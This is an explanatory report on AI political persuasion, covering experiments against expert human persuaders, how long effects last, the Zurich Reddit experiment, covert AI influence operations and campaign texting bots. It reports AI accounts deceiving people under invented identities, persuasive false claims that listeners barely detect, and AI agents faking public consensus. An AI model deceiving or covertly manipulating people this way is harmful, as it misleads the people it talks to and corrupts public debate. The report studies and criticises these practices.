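In the first three experiments, paid British volunteers rated their agreement with one of ten policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human persuader or an AI, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. Persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants could leave after two exchanges. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine. This made the comparison fairer, but a campaign that did the same would fail the test of freedom from manipulation.

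The AI side used six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each was told to supply facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was 132 ordinary survey workers. To find better persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament over three weeks with 1,154 competitors, and 87 of the top performers went on to face the AI. The third group was 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals by vote and were paid to spend about eight hours researching them. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performer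 in each group except the ordinary survey workers won £1,000.

After losing, 43 of the debaters returned to spend eight hours using a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person. The tool also showed what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) |
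|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13.9 |

The AI figure is an average from the first two experiments. Including the third, which tested the canvassers, lowers it to about 12.9, but AI still leads every group.

Coaching made the debaters write longer messages with more facts, but it may not have made them more persuasive. In a direct comparison, the estimated gain in persuasion was only 1.0 point, with a plausible range from −0.5 to 2.5.

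A group average could hide a few people who were as good as the AI, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points. Their method pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average, which is sensible when most persuaders held only 8 to 25 conversations, but it makes an exceptional individual harder to spot. Without that adjustment, three persuaders beat the AI by enough to pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. If all 318 had equalled the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such results (0.05 × 318).

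The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable, who also had less room to move. It was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

### An AI held to human speed

The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether this difference explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a constrained version of the AI to the second experiment, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

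The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new limit each day to bring the overall average back to the target:

next limit = (target − share of conversations completed × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share completed)

If 40% of the conversations are complete and the AI has averaged 60 words per message, the next limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. In the end, the constrained AI averaged 55 words.

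At that length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (plausible range −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI moved people 4.2 points further than the constrained one. The researchers assigned participants to the two versions at random, so this is good evidence that the constraint caused the drop.

It is less clear which part of the constraint mattered. Fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, but participants also had less to read and waited longer. Their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the AI had mainly lost its advantage in information.

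The constrained AI also seemed more human, by 7.5 points, which suggests another explanation. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), everyone discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with an LLM, but some people believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. Participants in the contest with debaters may well have guessed that a partner who produced 300 words instantly was a machine. Slowing the AI down may have made them more inclined to argue.

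### What claim density can and can't explain

The researchers' preferred explanation is claim density. They compared 13 groups of conversations from the first two experiments, some with humans and some with versions of the AI. Differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups (R² = 0.89). The relationship is logarithmic, so moving from 10 claims to 20 goes with about the same gain in persuasive effect as moving from 20 to 40.

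Other results support this account. The pattern held among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone. The number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words, which suggests that padding a message wouldn't help much. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

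But, as in the large British study, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, so an R² of 0.89 across 13 group averages doesn't prove that making more claims made people more persuasive. A champion debater may make more claims than a survey worker and also choose better arguments, explain them more clearly and respond better to objections.

Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

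The comparison between the constrained AI and the coached debaters also fits the claim-density account badly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.5. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The unconstrained AI made 37, about 1.6 doublings more, and gained 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. By this rough estimate, the constrained AI should have beaten the coached debaters by more than 3 points. Either the debaters persuaded more with each claim or something besides claims helped them.

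When Costello and colleagues shortened their chatbot's answers in *Just the Facts*, the number of claims fell from about 26 per conversation to 18, but they found no loss of effectiveness. This is weak counterevidence because, by the same rough calculation, the change should have reduced the effect by only about 1.5 points, too little for that experiment to detect reliably. A better test would randomly vary the number of claims while keeping message length and pace the same.

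The question matters more as chatbots make more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave a newer model the same persuasive instruction used in the large British study and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. The newer model is the most obvious reason for the increase, although the researchers didn't test old and new models side by side.

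### Listeners could barely detect inaccuracy

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). This suggests that false claims also persuaded people, but it is weak evidence on its own, because persuaders who make more claims usually make a larger number of accurate claims too.

More worryingly, participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Self-reported learning, which several other studies of AI conversation rely on, is therefore a poor guide to whether people are better informed.

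The fact-checking was automated, and its mistakes would make listeners look somewhat worse at spotting errors than they are. But an experiment with known correct answers supports the same conclusion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an LLM that argued for an assigned answer, which was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

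When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which assistant to trust. They followed the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, though the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. In politics, feedback is often slow or disputed. A voter who accepts a chatbot's claim that a new sentencing law will reduce crime may wait years for the crime figures and then hear several explanations for them.

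If listeners can't screen out false claims, accuracy depends on the people who build and use the systems. In the contest with human experts, some models were more accurate than the experts and others were far less accurate. A campaign that chose a model only by how far it moved opinion couldn't tell from its audience's response whether the model was accurate.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again. Half of them had held their conversation at least ten months earlier. Previous follow-ups of AI conversations stopped at one or two months, so this is the longest test yet of whether AI political persuasion lasts.

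| | Immediate effect (points) | Effect after 5 to 10 months (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

Both columns cover the same conversations. Dividing the rounded figures gives 15% for AI rather than the reported 14%, but the uncertainty is far larger than that difference. The AI's later effect could plausibly be from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or roughly 3% to 26% of the original effect. The humans' later effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

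Months later, the AI's lead over humans had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 2.4. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and the people who answered it may differ from those who didn't. But people who had talked to AI and people who had talked to humans returned at similar rates, and the lead remained after several adjustments for dropout.

Most of the persuasion therefore faded. Retention was lower than the 36% to 42% the large British study found after one month, which suggests the decline continues. Doorstep canvassing on immigration policy kept a far larger share of its effect, but the effect was much smaller to begin with.

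The remaining 1.9 points matter partly because they help show that the original change was real. Some of the 12.9 points may have come from politeness or careless answering, but those can't easily explain an effect that people still show months later.

The elaboration likelihood model implies that if AI changes people's minds because its claims come too fast for them to think of objections, the change should fade faster than one produced by a slower human argument. The result counts against this prediction, because the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. The figures are too uncertain to show that it kept a larger share.

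An effect of 1.9 points is not negligible by the standards of political advertising, since the average advertisement in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments had an immediate effect of 1.2 points. The comparison favors the AI, because those advertisements were about presidential candidates and a 14-minute conversation requires far more of people. Still, a retention rate of 14% can't be read as "no effect", because the initial effect was unusually large.

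How much the fading matters depends on the purpose. A campaign that reaches voters in the final week before an election only needs their new opinions to last until they vote. For anyone worried that AI could permanently change what a population thinks, a remaining effect of 1.9 points from one conversation is much less alarming than the immediate result, unless the effects of repeated conversations add up.

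### Donations to charity

A persuader who changes opinions may not be able to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask people in Britain to sign real petitions during conversations. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the AI versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, yet it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

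Signing also rose mostly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't. Getting supporters to act seems to differ from persuading opponents, so claim density may explain the AI's success at one but not the other.

The researchers therefore changed the AI's instructions for the fourth experiment against human experts. Claude Opus 4.6 told people what a donation to Save the Children would achieve in practice. Its opponents were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each of the 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

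People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give and obtained larger gifts from those who did.

About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave, and the difference between AI and canvassers was 1.4 pence, with a plausible range from −2.2 to 5.0. A fading effect on donations matters less than a fading change of opinion, because the charity keeps the first donation, but there is no sign that the conversations turned people into regular donors.

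Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. This is a strong objection, because participants had only just received the money as a bonus, and nobody asked them for their savings or a monthly payment.

### Strangers, paid to type

Linch also doubts the larger conclusion. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and holding mass attention, and places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional. In making this judgment, Linch gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of AI persuasion in the world than to experiments in contrived settings, and also draws on a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found no significant difference between humans and LLMs. But those studies used older models, and a 2-point change in public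 opinion would be very hard to notice without a control group. Still, Linch is right that winning one kind of contest doesn't make a system better at persuasion in general.

Participants in the contest had agreed to take part and were paid about £12 an hour, so nobody had to stop them in the street or get them to open a message. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise accept that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness, and that few people would spend 14 minutes with a political chatbot unpaid.

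Typing also prevented expert canvassers from using their voice, face and timing to persuade, and the software stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. Speech would limit the AI as well, since 294 words take about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace. If the AI's lead depends on how fast it can deliver information, that lead should shrink in a spoken conversation. How much humans would gain is less certain, because other experiments have found that video persuades only slightly better than text, and that skilled listening adds nothing to persuasion in video calls.

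The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, a doctor or a respected colleague starts with trust that a debating champion doesn't have, so the experiments can't show whether AI would be more persuasive than someone the listener already trusts.

Finally, each effect comes from a single conversation about an issue. Many participants returned for further sessions, but each session within an experiment covered a different proposal. People who use a chatbot every day might hear the same case many times, which could keep the effect from fading or make them tired of the case. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some data for studying this, with more than 30,000 turns of conversation from 770 Italian adults over four waves. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied heavily on AI advice from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that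 the advice was wrong. Repeated use may therefore do little to make people more cautious if nobody tells them which of the chatbot's claims were false.

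## AI accounts posing as people: the Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without their consent. The researchers reported very high success rates, but on a weak measure, and they deceived a forum that depends on its members being real people. Participants in the contest between AI and expert persuaders also didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but they had all agreed to take part in a study.

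### What the researchers did

r/ChangeMyView has almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion with reasons for it, and others try to change that person's mind. Every direct reply has to challenge at least part of the opinion. If a reply makes the poster reconsider or modify the view, the poster awards its author a "delta" (Δ).

An unpublished and anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply:

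- generic, written from the post alone;
- personalised, for which another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics;
- community-aligned, written by a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content. The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

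| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalised replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters. The researchers assigned the three kinds of reply at random, which allowed a fair comparison. Personal information made almost no difference, as in the large British experiments, and training a model to imitate successful comments roughly halved its success.

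The comparison with humans is much less reliable. People choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, while the AI answered only posts that didn't require knowledge of recent events. The researchers found that faster replies, topic and readability didn't explain the AI's lead, but other differences might. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that some of the "human" comments may also have come from AI.

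The researchers also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because of later deletions. If unconvinced posters were more likely to delete, the remaining posts would overstate how persuasive the AI was. If deletions were equally common for all three kinds of reply and none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the personalised rate would be 0.18 × 478 ÷ 1,061, or about 8%. That is still well above the human baseline, so deletions alone probably don't explain the result.

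### What a delta measures

A delta can mean anything from a small concession to a complete reversal. In an example from the draft, a poster who wants higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects gives a delta to someone who raised factors the poster had ignored, but doesn't say whether the original view has changed.

The 18% is therefore a share of comments, not a persuasive effect of 18 points. If the posters who gave deltas moved by 5 points on a 100-point scale and nobody else moved, the average change would be 0.18 × 5, or 0.9 points. If they moved by 50 points, it would be 9. The researchers never asked posters to rate their opinions, so the average change can't be calculated from the draft.

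Posters award deltas in public, on a forum where people come to have their views challenged, so some deltas may be a courtesy to a good opponent. Even sincere changes of mind can fade, as most of the AI's effect did after the contest with expert humans. The researchers didn't ask posters again later, so the Reddit data don't show whether these changes lasted any better.

### From ethics review to apology

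The university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received the request for ethics review in April 2024, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The request covered four studies of whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debates about values, one of them using AI agents in online forums. The ethics committee considered the forum study "exceptionally challenging", according to the university's statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't legally binding. The draft mentions none of this and says only that the committee approved the study.

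In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, the forum's moderators also say that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The Atlantic reports that the researchers refused the moderators' request to apologise and not publish. After more than a month of discussion, the moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes an accompanying note in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the study was important enough to justify doing so.

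The university at first largely supported publication. It had given the principal investigator a formal warning, but it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Two days after the moderators' announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, stopped using the data and offered users a full apology. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

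### Consent and invented identities

The simplest objection is that nobody consented. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that research participants provide a service, so researchers must inform them of the risks even when those are low. Posters who asked for counterarguments hadn't agreed to be studied or to have their ethnicity and politics inferred from old comments. The researchers falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent.

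The accounts also invented identities. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, and a third wrote "as a Black man" who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Like an AI canvasser's invented stories, these identities were false evidence, because a reader may give an opinion about racism more weight if it seems to come from a Black person's experience. The comments therefore fail the test of freedom from manipulation. They also spoke for real survivors and Black people, who had no chance to object.

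The experiment also harmed the forum itself, and would have done so even if the AI had persuaded nobody. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether the forum could serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were arguing with people. Someone who suspects they are arguing with a bot has less reason to listen or write a careful answer, even when the other person is real.

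Several scholars told The Atlantic that the Reddit experiment was worse than Facebook's "emotional contagion" study, which altered users' news feeds for a week in 2012 to see whether their moods would change. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the Facebook study altered more than 689,000 feeds. The Reddit experiment involved far fewer people, but its AI accounts addressed them individually under false identities.

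### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that a realistic test required people to be unaware of the AI, because a malicious operator wouldn't disclose it either. This is a serious argument, since people may respond differently when they know they are in an experiment or talking to a machine.

But researchers can conceal the AI without concealing the research, as the contest with expert humans showed. On Reddit, the researchers could have asked the moderators whether members would accept occasional undisclosed tests, with a full explanation afterwards. Members might have refused, or they might have agreed and then been more suspicious than usual, which would have made the experiment somewhat less realistic. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum had taken part in several studies and gladly helps researchers who ask first.

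The philosopher Christian Tarsney also told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most humans. The Reddit experiment added a natural setting, but it had no follow-up and did not measure how far opinions moved, so it showed little about how that setting affects persuasion.

The researchers' second defence was that they had checked every comment and none argued for harmful positions. The Atlantic found that the AI had defended, among other things, the theory that a controlled demolition brought down the World Trade Center. Checking the comments also couldn't remove the harm caused by misrepresenting who was speaking.

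The researchers' critics mostly agree that the subject is socially important. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical but defend research of this kind when it is done openly. Other scholars fear that the uproar will make such research harder. The unpublished results can't inform the public much, since outsiders can't fully check them.

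According to the draft, no user voiced a suspicion during the experiment, which suggests that AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Reddit itself detected some of the accounts. Pursuit reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and a spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of them before the researchers came forward.

### Persuasion and false consensus

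The Reddit accounts tried to win arguments one at a time. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about swarms of AI agents that coordinate with little human direction, join communities and fabricate agreement. They think such swarms could influence whole populations, though they don't consider this inevitable.

False consensus can change what people believe others think about an issue without persuading them to change their own views, and it doesn't require good arguments. Suppose 40 residents discuss closing a street to cars, and 24, or 60%, are in favour. If someone adds 40 AI accounts that all oppose the plan, supporters become 24 of 80 voices, or 30%. No resident has changed their mind, but each now sees a large majority against the closure. Some supporters may stop speaking up, and a councillor who reads the forum may drop the plan.

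Agreement among strangers is useful evidence when they reached their views separately. Someone who operates 40 accounts expresses one opinion 40 times, which gives that person far more than an equal voice. Fact-checkers may find nothing wrong, because every comment could be accurate. If the residents change their minds, it will be partly because of a majority that doesn't exist.

Persuasion experiments usually measure only participants' own opinions, so they would miss much of this. To detect false consensus, researchers would also have to ask participants what they think the public believes and whether they are willing to disagree with it. The Reddit experiment didn't test this, so its delta rates are not evidence that a swarm would succeed in creating false consensus. Requiring AI accounts to identify themselves would address both harms if operators complied, but covert operators have a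 strong incentive not to.

### Documented cases in 2025 and 2026

Some operations have tried to simulate public agreement or interest. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted covert operations linked to China and others that likely came from Russia and Iran, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China's US disinformation campaigns* describes a China-linked operation in which some fake accounts published posts and others replied to make the posts look organic. Some posts supported the closure of the US foreign aid agency and others opposed it, so the operation can't have aimed simply to win that argument.

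Bots can fake popularity without conversing with anyone. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated posts before the US midterm elections, including AI-made videos of celebrities attacking Democrats (quoted in Political Wire, *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos*, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes another Russian campaign that faked expertise by promoting a supposed community of experts called the International Burke Institute. It reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere.

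AI-generated people have also appeared in American politics. The New York Times identified at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated influencers who praised Donald Trump, and Trump reposted content from at least one such avatar, according to Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026). These accounts presented their opinions as those of ordinary supporters, unlike a campaign that uses AI under its own name. Similar accounts can have many separate creators, so the number alone doesn't prove coordination.

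How close any of this comes to a swarm depends on how much the AI does on its own. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses the term only for systems of several agents that coordinate, persist and adapt. It excludes people who use AI to write posts, as well as centrally managed networks of invented personas. Under this definition, it finds no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale.

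The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises the closest cases, which come from a New York Times investigation in September 2026. US officials said that agents built on Chinese open models had handled every stage of influence campaigns, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. Investigators traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. One of the firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Its co-founder said this was defensive research, not an influence campaign, and that the agents hadn't been very good at boosting engagement.

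Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports an earlier, less certain case. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe AI personas that adapt in real time and seem to target Taiwan and Hong Kong, but the documents may describe what the company hopes to sell as well as what it has done.

Estimates of the number of fake accounts also differ. In August 2026, X said it had found a Chinese network of 200,000 bots, but only about 200 of them (0.1%) were posting against AI data centres, the part of the operation that attracted attention (TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* estimates that China and Russia each had between 5,000 and 11,000 fake accounts active on X throughout 2024–2026, with no major increase, and that their output fell by half. The two sources probably count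 different things, but the second offers no evidence that AI agents caused a surge in new accounts.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of their influence, since bots may mostly be talking to one another. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

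## Campaign bots and voters' chatbots in the 2026 US midterm elections

In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, some campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters, and many voters asked chatbots for help with their ballots. Campaigns have to spend money to get voters into a conversation, but voters who ask a chatbot for advice start one themselves.

### How campaigns text with AI

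Republican strategist Eric Wilson says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a human still writes and sends the first text in almost all cases. The AI takes over when the voter replies. One firm, Convos, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the AI then works from campaign-approved material, records what the voter cares about and sometimes tries to change the voter's mind.

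It is hard to know how many campaigns do this, because many prefer not to talk about it. Convos said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 by July 2026. Another firm, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. For comparison, American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

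Vector also said that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If each text went to a different person, 2.5 million texts would bring 125,000 to 250,000 replies and 12,500 to 50,000 long exchanges. The firm's count of conversations therefore probably includes only the longer ones. By that count, about one text in a hundred led to a conversation. All these figures come from Vector, which has an interest in making them look good because it sells the service.

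Supporters say the technology helps campaigns hear from people they would otherwise never reach. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people don't want. His campaign used AI texting anyway because it wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. Convos compares its product to an excellent volunteer who answers within 30 seconds in any language. That would be especially useful to a campaign with few real volunteers.

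A voter's complaint to a campaign bot about a hospital closure reaches the candidate only if someone on the campaign reads the record of the conversation. The few voters who talk with the bot may also care about different things from those who ignore its text, so a campaign that treats the concerns of those who talk as public opinion could be badly misled.

Critics object first to the deception. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told NPR that campaigns should tell voters immediately when they are talking to a persuasive bot. He thinks a disclaimer would help a lot but would defeat the purpose of a medium that began with volunteers writing to voters. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive campaigns, worries that a bot will give false information or that someone will goad it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. These risks are real, although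 both men's firms sell campaigns other ways to reach voters.

A simpler complaint is that people already get too many texts. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, Ohio, receives up to five political messages a day and finds them extremely annoying. She also said that even if an AI is presented as a source of good information, she has no idea who is behind it.

### What a conversation costs

A campaign's chatbot can persuade only people who reply to it, so the number who reply limits the campaign's influence, however good the chatbot is.

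People also dislike the idea of such outreach. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom a description of a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the contact came from a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. In both countries, people considered the AI's outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. They also rated openly persuasive outreach worse than informational outreach.

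Willingness to take part was the only outcome without a consistent AI penalty. Using AI may therefore hurt a campaign's reputation more than its reply rate, though respondents were judging a description, and ignoring a real text takes no effort. The penalty also gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI where the law allows it.

Chen and colleagues tried to put a price on exposure in their 2025 framework. Their calculation amounts to:

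cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of people reached whose view changes lastingly

For the second number, they used their experiment on lower tuition for undocumented students. A chatbot and a video each raised the share of people supporting the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. To find the cost of a conversation, they recruited people in three ways and compared the results with unskippable YouTube ads.

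| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The cost comparison depends heavily on the assumed effects. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because field experiments so often find almost no effect. They did not apply a similar reduction to the chatbot's effect. If advertisements kept 14% of their effect, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures.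 If they kept only about 2%, they would cost the same as the cheapest chatbot method.

The researchers used an advertising price of $50 per thousand views, which practitioners reported from the 2024 election, while Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, advertising would cost about $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, even with the 1% assumption.

One reason to reduce the chatbot's estimated effect less is that someone typing replies is paying attention, whereas a YouTube viewer may be looking away. But not reducing it at all would be too generous, because the transcripts suggested that the paid survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Facebook and Instagram. The estimate of $48 to $74 against $100 is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper. It is better evidence that recruitment accounts for most of the cost,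 since advertising in the unpaid test cost $3.63 per conversation and running the model cost about 5 cents.

Newer models could make the calculation more favorable to chatbots, since they outperformed a short video on the same tuition policy in the later experiments by Chen and colleagues. But it is unknown whether that lead would last.

Finding enough people is harder still. The researchers estimated that talking to all 110,000 American users of their survey platform would persuade only 5,500 voters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation on Facebook and Instagram, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. That is just under 1%, close to Vector's rate for text messages. If the same rates held, showing the invitation to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters.

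### From a million texts to votes

The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the effect of winning someone's support for a tuition policy, which may not change their vote. A hypothetical campaign shows how much can be lost between sending a text and gaining a vote for a candidate.

1. The campaign sends one text to each of a million voters. At Vector's rate, 1% of them, or 10,000 people, have a conversation with the AI.
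2. Each conversation works as well as those in the 2024 presidential experiment by Lin and colleagues, where each candidate's chatbot moved people by about 1.4 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference.
3. As in that experiment, a third of the effect remains after a month. That leaves about 0.5 points among the people who talked, or 0.005 points across everyone the campaign texted.

This shift can't simply be converted into votes. A voter who moves from 20 to 25 on the scale still prefers the opponent, and one who moves from 80 to 85 already preferred the candidate. The same average shift might change many votes if voters start near the midpoint, or none if they start far from it.

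Stated voting intention is a better guide. In the presidential experiment, each chatbot changed it by about 1.5 percentage points, assuming the two were equally effective. If that effect also shrinks to a third, the campaign changes the voting intentions of about 50 of its 10,000 people. If 60% of those 50 vote, it gains about 30 votes.

At an assumed price of 3 cents a text, the campaign has spent $30,000, or $1,000 per vote. Each conversation cost $3, about the same as in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The cost per vote is much higher than the cost of changing a mind in those tests, mainly because changing someone's choice of president is harder than changing their view on tuition fees.

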